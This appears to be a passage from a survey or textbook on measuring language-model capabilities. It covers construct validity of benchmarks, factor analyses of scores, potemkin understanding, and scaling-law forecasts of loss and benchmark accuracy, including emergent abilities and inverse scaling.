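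Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an alternative in 1955, in which a capability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations with other capabilities and observable tasks. Freiesleben illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and one general factor at the top. A researcher would first write down which scores should correlate. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check the correlations. If models scored very well on reasoning but very badly on working memory, either the tests or the network would be wrong.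 The correlations alone would not be enough to tell which, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. Results on the same 500 problems might support the claim that model A will do better than model B in next year's competition, but not the claim that A can check an insurer's prices. Freiesleben and Zezulka build on this argument-based account in their approach to benchmarks, which states the premises behind a claim and limits the claim to what the evidence supports. Whoever makes the claim has to spell it out, but doesn't have to find a reasoning mechanism inside the model.

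Freiesleben is also the first author of that 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper prefers the network account for claims about capabilities. It argues that Messick and Kane say little about what reasoning is, which leaves it unclear what an argument from scores to "reasoning" is meant to establish. The disagreement between the papers is limited, because both treat the accounts as largely complementary and the earlier one uses examples, image classification and the prediction of teenagers' life outcomes, where a description of the task nearly settles what the scores should measure. In practice, the accounts differ in where they start. The network account starts with a theory, before anyone writes a test item, while the argument-based account starts with the claim that someone wants to make. A theory of reasoning is necessary for a developer that advertises a model's reasoning, but not for a company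 choosing a model for tax forms.

Kearns and Freiesleben disagree more sharply about whether to begin with human psychology. Freiesleben would start there because readers take "reasoning" to mean what it means for people. Kearns objects that people, unlike language models, have not memorised large parts of the test material and that their scores can't be predicted from their size. Some evidence supports Kearns. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and tried to fit the results of 591 models. According to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit with those abilities and ended up with a general factor plus one mixed factor. But nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure the theory's abilities, so Freiesleben could still attribute the poor fit to the tests.

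### How often benchmark papers deal with validity

Bean and colleagues checked what benchmark authors do in practice. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same list of questions about each.

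Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results. The usual error bars assume randomly drawn items, so for most of these benchmarks they would mislead readers about how well the score carries over to other items.

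About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was low, because the reviewers also counted papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The coding involved a fair amount of judgement. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.524). On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time. Small differences between the percentages so mean little, although 16% for statistics is low even allowing for this disagreement. The review also gives a benchmark that nobody uses the same weight as a famous one, so it describes the habits of academic authors better than the tests that developers report when they launch a model.

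### From many scores to a few abilities

One test has its own quirks, so researchers often try to infer capabilities from many tests at once. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this with single questions. In one common version, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. For a four-option question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a model of ability 0 has a 62.5% chance and a model of ability 2 has a 91% chance. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed answers. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its a comes out negative, which is a good reason to check the answer key.

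Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a simpler version to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's, at high effort, is 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 4, they would score 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability can thus produce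 a difference of 10 points on one benchmark and 62 on another.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, uses this method with newer data and rescaled numbers. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula works fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, they appear to have fitted it to these same scores, so the figure measures fit rather than prediction.

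They also compared the index with an outside measure, the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. This is good evidence of convergent validity, but newer models do better on both measures, so some of the agreement may only reflect progress over time.

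Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These differences suggest that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images, though Ho and colleagues call the evidence weak.

Factor analysis allows for several abilities. Its basic equation is

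x = Lf + e

where x lists a model's scores on all the benchmarks, f lists its levels of a few unobserved abilities, e is whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, and the table L contains the "loadings", which say how strongly each score depends on each ability. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single ability and nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they are both coding tests and actually correlate at 0.9, a second ability that only coding tests share could account for the difference.

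In factor analysis, researchers name each factor themselves, choosing a label such as "reasoning" after looking at which benchmarks load on it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical and not cognitive, which is a sensible warning against reading much into the labels. The number of factors also depends partly on researchers' choices. That paper found eight factors in results from 60 models on 44 benchmarks, while an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three in results from 29 models on 27 tasks. The two studies used different data and different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

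### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns suspected that the abilities found by factor analysis often just reflect a language model's size. The structured capabilities model therefore includes size as a separate, known influence. In this model, each ability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the scores depend on the abilities through an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory, with room for error. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

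Ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which tracked model size and accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model, which includes an S-shaped curve and model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. The results don't support this well, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

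Kearns also tested how well the structured model predicts scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns used the model to estimate abilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and then predicted the top 20%. Kearns compared this with two other methods. One used principal components, which summarise the scores without allowing for errors peculiar to one test, and the other used only the language models' size.

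| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Scores on other tasks clearly help to predict a model's score on a new task better than its size does. The method's advantage over principal components is much less certain. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637. The reported test seems not to account for both methods predicting the same tasks, but comparing them task by task still gives a p-value of about 0.18, and neither value is significant. About 70% of the advantage comes from one task, which involves working out when events happened. Without it, the two methods' averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. All 19 tasks also come from the same collection and use the same answer format, so the experiment doesn't show that the abilities carry over to other kinds of work, such as writing software.

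### One general ability or shared training

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks.

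The evidence for apparent exceptions is thin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But the paper required only five models to compute a correlation. With five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

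Scores on different tests can share a strong common factor even if no general ability produces it. Suppose that writing and arithmetic depend on separate mechanisms in a model, so that improving one does nothing for the other. Suppose also that developers improve the training for both every year. If the yearly trend accounts for three quarters of the variation in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.75 across models from many years, but not at all among models from the same year.

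Part of the common factor appears to reflect a model's release date and size. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 points. Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

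What remains after both adjustments could reflect either a general ability or shared training, because models of the same age and size still differ in the quality of their data and in how much further training they received. The adjustments may also remove too much. If newer models have more general ability, subtracting the effect of release date also subtracts some of that ability.

In the experiment that trained 61 models on each test's type of task before they took it, the benchmarks' rankings agreed more after the training. Unequal training on these tasks therefore seems to have hidden part of the common factor in this experiment rather than created it. This supports the view that the common factor reflects something general, although that might again be mostly model size.

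Better evidence would come from training a model further on mathematics alone and checking whether its scores in law and coding also rise. Under either explanation, a buyer can often estimate roughly how a model trained in the usual way will do on one test from its scores on others. The explanations differ for models trained in unusual ways. If the correlations come from training on everything at once, a model trained heavily on code may be no better at anything else, and its coding scores would be a poor guide to its performance on other tests.

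### Whether economic benchmarks measure something of their own

Developers increasingly report results on tests that imitate paid work, and Zhu asked whether four of these tests measure anything that the other benchmarks don't. The four are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) and two tests of customer-service agents. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

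The four tests did not form a factor of their own under Zhu's chosen rule. Zhu then hid each test in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more. So the full set of scores contains more information than an average, but these results don't show a separate capability for paid work.

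Zhu concludes that anyone who claims validity should specify which kind of test supports the claim, because looking for a separate factor and predicting hidden scores gave different answers. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because with only 96 configurations a separate factor has to be large to be detected, while a small gain in prediction can be significant.

The predictions are also less precise than 77% suggests. The simple average was typically off by 0.47 standard deviations, which would be about 7 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. That is larger than most of the gaps between leading models in launch tables. A buyer can use scores on other benchmarks to judge whether a model is roughly in the top group on a new test, but not to predict which of two close rivals will score higher.

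### When models take tests written for people

Many benchmarks borrow questions from human exams. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

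Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule f that labels every possible example valid or invalid. The correct rule is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose rule agrees with f\* on all of them has the correct rule. A model might agree with f\* on the whole keystone and still have the wrong rule, because it may misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story.

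AIME would be a good example if models really did fail with large numbers. People who can solve its problems can also multiply large numbers, given time, so there is no need to test that skill separately. If a model lacked the skill, readers could wrongly infer from its AIME score that it had it.

Mancoridis and colleagues claim more than their argument shows when they write that human benchmarks are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. It is enough that every misunderstanding a model can have, however strange, leads to a wrong answer somewhere in the keystone. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't challenge ordinary generalisation. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind.

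To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

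The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for judging only, so that guessing between yes and no would count as 1. The models therefore got about 28% of the judging questions wrong and failed about 40% of the time on the other two tasks. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves all three rates, which gives about 20% for producing and editing.

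The post's better objection is that the study did not compare models with people. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they did not test any people. Without such a test, the results show a gap between defining a concept and using it, but they don't show that the gap is peculiar to models.

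They also tried a stricter keystone that added several correct judgements to the definition, and found only modest improvement. But their standard for understanding was severe, since it required ten further correct answers. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 60% of the time. A more general problem with treating understanding as a fixed rule is that sampling adds chance to a model's answers, so some of its errors may be slips, like those of careless people, rather than misunderstandings.

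In another experiment, the models judged examples they had produced themselves. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. All the models are far behind today's best, so these rates are out of date, but a newer model could also pass an exam while making mistakes that the exam's writers never thought to check for.

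Test designers can write items on which a shortcut and understanding lead to different answers. For example, they can alter old mathematics problems so that memorised solutions no longer work. They can also rate each item by the abilities it demands, which can show what a test leaves out. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) took the first approach further by using invented languages. They described each language's unusual rules in plain English and gave no examples, so that copying common patterns of text would usually produce a wrong answer. They ran five model set-ups 50 times on each rule. Every reported rule was followed by at least one set-up, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. These results are good evidence that the models did more than copy patterns on these tasks. They don't show how reliably the models follow such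 rules, since performance varied widely, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction occurs.

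## Predicting scores from model size, data and compute

A large training run is expensive, so developers try to predict its results from smaller models trained in the same way. They can predict a model's loss much more reliably than its score on a particular benchmark.

### Loss and the scaling law

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. An average of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11% for the right token.

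This average falls along a regular curve as models get larger and train on more text. A common formula for the curve, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those two terms shrink.

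Suppose E = 1.8, A = 200, B = 740 and a = b = 0.3. These constants are invented to make the arithmetic easy: multiplying N or D by ten halves the corresponding term. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.80 |
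| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.05 |

The 100-billion-parameter model with only 20 billion tokens uses as much compute as the 10-billion-parameter model but has a higher loss. With so little text, even an infinitely large model could not get below 2.40. Returns also diminish when size and data increase together. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.5 and the next by 0.25.

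To make a forecast, a developer trains a range of small models, finds the constants that best fit their losses, and puts the large model's N and D into the formula.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

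OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval's programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, and GPT-4's result was very close to it. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

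OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on some HumanEval problems, not its score on the whole benchmark. The method works only for problems that each of the smaller models solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict when a model will start to solve problems that smaller ones never solve. Models with the same average logarithm can also have different average pass rates. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first has an average pass rate of 50% and the second 30%.

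OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. The model reads about a bet and has to decide whether taking it was right, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad bet, even if the player wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the solved examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model may wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

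OpenAI planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before large training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. Some developers have since published forecasting methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The paper comes from Apple, which released all the losses and benchmark results behind it.

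### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in larger models, but that unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what those models will do once people use them. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version did so 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time.

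The paper compares predicting a single skill to predicting the weather for a single day, which is harder than predicting it for a whole season. The average loss over all text can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 0, the overall loss would fall by only 0.00003.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Scores stay near chance up to a certain scale and then rise well above it. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one solved example in the prompt, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google later trained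 PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance. This showed that scaling up was enough, which no one could have predicted from GPT-3's scores.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that only a completely correct answer counts. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

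| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers that are wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model that gets 60% of tokens right gets only 0.6% of whole answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score 0 or 1.

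To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For longer answers, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. Testing on more questions also showed that even the smaller models' accuracy was above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The percentage is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so the abilities could have appeared under other rules too.

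Their other count from BIG-Bench, that at most 5 of 39 scoring rules ever produced a jump, is less convincing because it relies on an index that divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the index is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

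The p^L calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. One missed carry, for example, can spoil several digits. If errors always occurred together, a model with 90% accuracy per token would get 90% of whole answers right, rather than the 35% that the calculation gives. Their experiments suggest that the approximation is still good enough for GPT-3's arithmetic.

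If a jump in scores comes from an all-or-nothing scoring rule, models were already improving before the score moved, and forecasters can measure that improvement. The all-or-nothing score can still matter in practice. For example, an accountant has little use for a total with even one wrong digit.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already called the scoring rule "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they rescored LaMDA, a Google model family, with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest).

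However, a better (lower) Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model can't identify the correct answer among four options, and puts 70% on one at random and 10% on each of the others, its score averages 1.02. If it puts 25% on every option, its score is 0.75, and the improvement comes only from being less overconfident. A smooth improvement like LaMDA's could partly come from reduced overconfidence.

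Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence for real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or amount of training. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in both languages, and a set of Chinese exams similar to MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores gradually rose.

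Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with smoother measures. The probability models gave to the correct option also began to rise only once loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge.

These results are good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every flat stretch. They are weaker evidence of sudden leaps, because scores rose gradually after the threshold. The threshold on the exams may partly reflect models learning to answer with a letter, since practice at a test's type of task can make an ability seem to emerge. On GSM8K, the scoring rule could still explain the flat stretch, because Du and colleagues did not rescore it. The value of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokens, so it isn't a general threshold for mathematics or exam questions.

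*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time. This shows that a model can change abruptly even when the scoring is not all-or-nothing, although using longer words is not in itself a new skill.

The flat stretch is a problem for forecasters whatever causes it. If every small model scores about 25% on a four-option test, forecasters can't use those scores to predict when the rise will begin.

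### When larger models do worse

Extrapolation is riskier still if a trend can reverse. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models more often correct it instead.

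McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. In the spelling task, what the model learned in training overrides the instruction in the prompt. Larger models may also copy human errors, such as mistakes in logic, more closely. In other tasks, the model mistakes a hard problem for a similar, easier one, such as rounding to decimal places instead of significant figures. The fourth cause is misleading examples in the prompt, as in Hindsight Neglect.

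A contest that pays people to find such tasks can't show how common they are. The judges awarded none of the larger prizes because no submission met the criteria. Most of the models had only been pretrained, so the results are a poor guide to what today's models get wrong.

These tasks remain relevant to forecasting because some of the trends reversed at larger scale. On several of the tasks, PaLM's scores fell with size at first and then rose. On a task where the model has to ignore an instruction hidden in its input, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

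### One-step and two-step forecasts

One of the two main ways developers forecast a benchmark score is the two-step method Meta used for Llama 3. It first uses compute to predict the loss a model will have on the benchmark's correct answers, then converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. This helps because loss can improve while accuracy is still at chance, but errors from the first step carry over into the second. Suppose accuracy rises from 34% to 91% as loss falls by 0.4. In the middle of that curve, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 9 points.

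The conversion from loss to accuracy is also unreliable for single questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy followed compute even less closely.

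Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A small model might give 2% to the correct answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with most of the rest going to tokens that aren't options. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model does. Some of these reversals cancel out over many questions, which is one reason averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends.

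Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate loss and predict accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

If 100 times as much compute halves −log Q, a model family that scores 20% will score 45% with 100 times the compute and 67% with 10,000 times. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula assumes a perfect model would score 100%, which is false when a benchmark has broken items, so they also offer a version with a lower maximum score.

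They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs that used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the smaller runs better but predicted the larger runs less accurately, so a close fit to existing models is not good evidence that a forecast will hold.

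### Why studies of these forecasts disagree

The results from Apple look hard to reconcile with *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a paper from earlier the same year. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a previous forecasting study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, had no clear trend, were too noisy, or rose suddenly.

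The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues required a straight line between a task's score and a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores followed an S-shaped curve would fail that test but could fit Apple's formula. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that fit one particular law, and a more flexible law might fit more tasks. But a flexible curve is harder to extrapolate, because the early part of an S looks much the same whether the rise will be large or small.

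Apple's researchers also left out much of what makes forecasting hard. They fitted their law for these predictions only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removed the flat stretches. They chose 12 popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, the source of many of the reported jumps. Their predictions covered a 6.7-fold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast.

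The third difference is how much the training varied. Apple used one architecture, one data mixture and a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text and found that small choices could change the result. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on program code. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study's models and changed direction in another's, though the two studies also differed in details such as the number of answer options.

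Apple's results support this explanation. When the researchers trained a second set of models on C4 alone, general knowledge scores still followed a regular trend, but coding and mathematics scores fell to chance. A law fitted to models trained on a different mixture of text would not have predicted those scores.

Forecasts are less accurate for unfamiliar models, even when the loss is known exactly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the usual loss-to-accuracy curves to predict scores from each model's true loss. Errors were about four times as large for new model families as for new runs of familiar ones. Their alternative is a small neural network that uses the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores for the rest. Over 66 tasks, it reduced the average error from 3.56 points to 1.99. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but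 not whether to start one.

The two 2025 papers are therefore compatible. If a developer keeps the training recipe fixed, chooses a benchmark on which the small models already beat chance, and scales up by a modest factor, the forecast will probably be within a few points of the actual score. Without those conditions, the developer can't assume a trend exists before seeing one in the data.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for predicting scores on benchmarks where small models score almost zero. The method makes each problem easier by revealing part of a worked solution. It then fits a single curve to scores across different amounts of compute and help, and uses the curve's value at zero help to predict the score on the original test.

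One forecast used models trained with at most 10^20 operations, which got almost nothing right on GSM8K without hints. The hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each token. The forecast for a model with 1,000 times as much compute was within 3 points of its real score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main charts leave out cases where every model scored above zero, and the advantage would probably be smaller there. But the results show that models can improve measurably while still scoring zero, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued about arithmetic.

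### What post-training does to a forecast

Most of these laws use pretraining compute, but developers train their models further after pretraining. This post-training includes training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It can raise scores without changing pretraining compute, so a law based only on pretraining compute can't account for the gain. Krajewski and colleagues state this limit, since they tested only models that had not been post-trained.

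In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. More recent results in mathematics are very different. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. To measure what a good training recipe can achieve, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute.

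On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period remained accurate for the next, with the share of newer models below it staying within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, too many newer models scored above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score on these problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These estimates hold only the number of parameters constant, so longer pretraining and better data may explain part of both increases.

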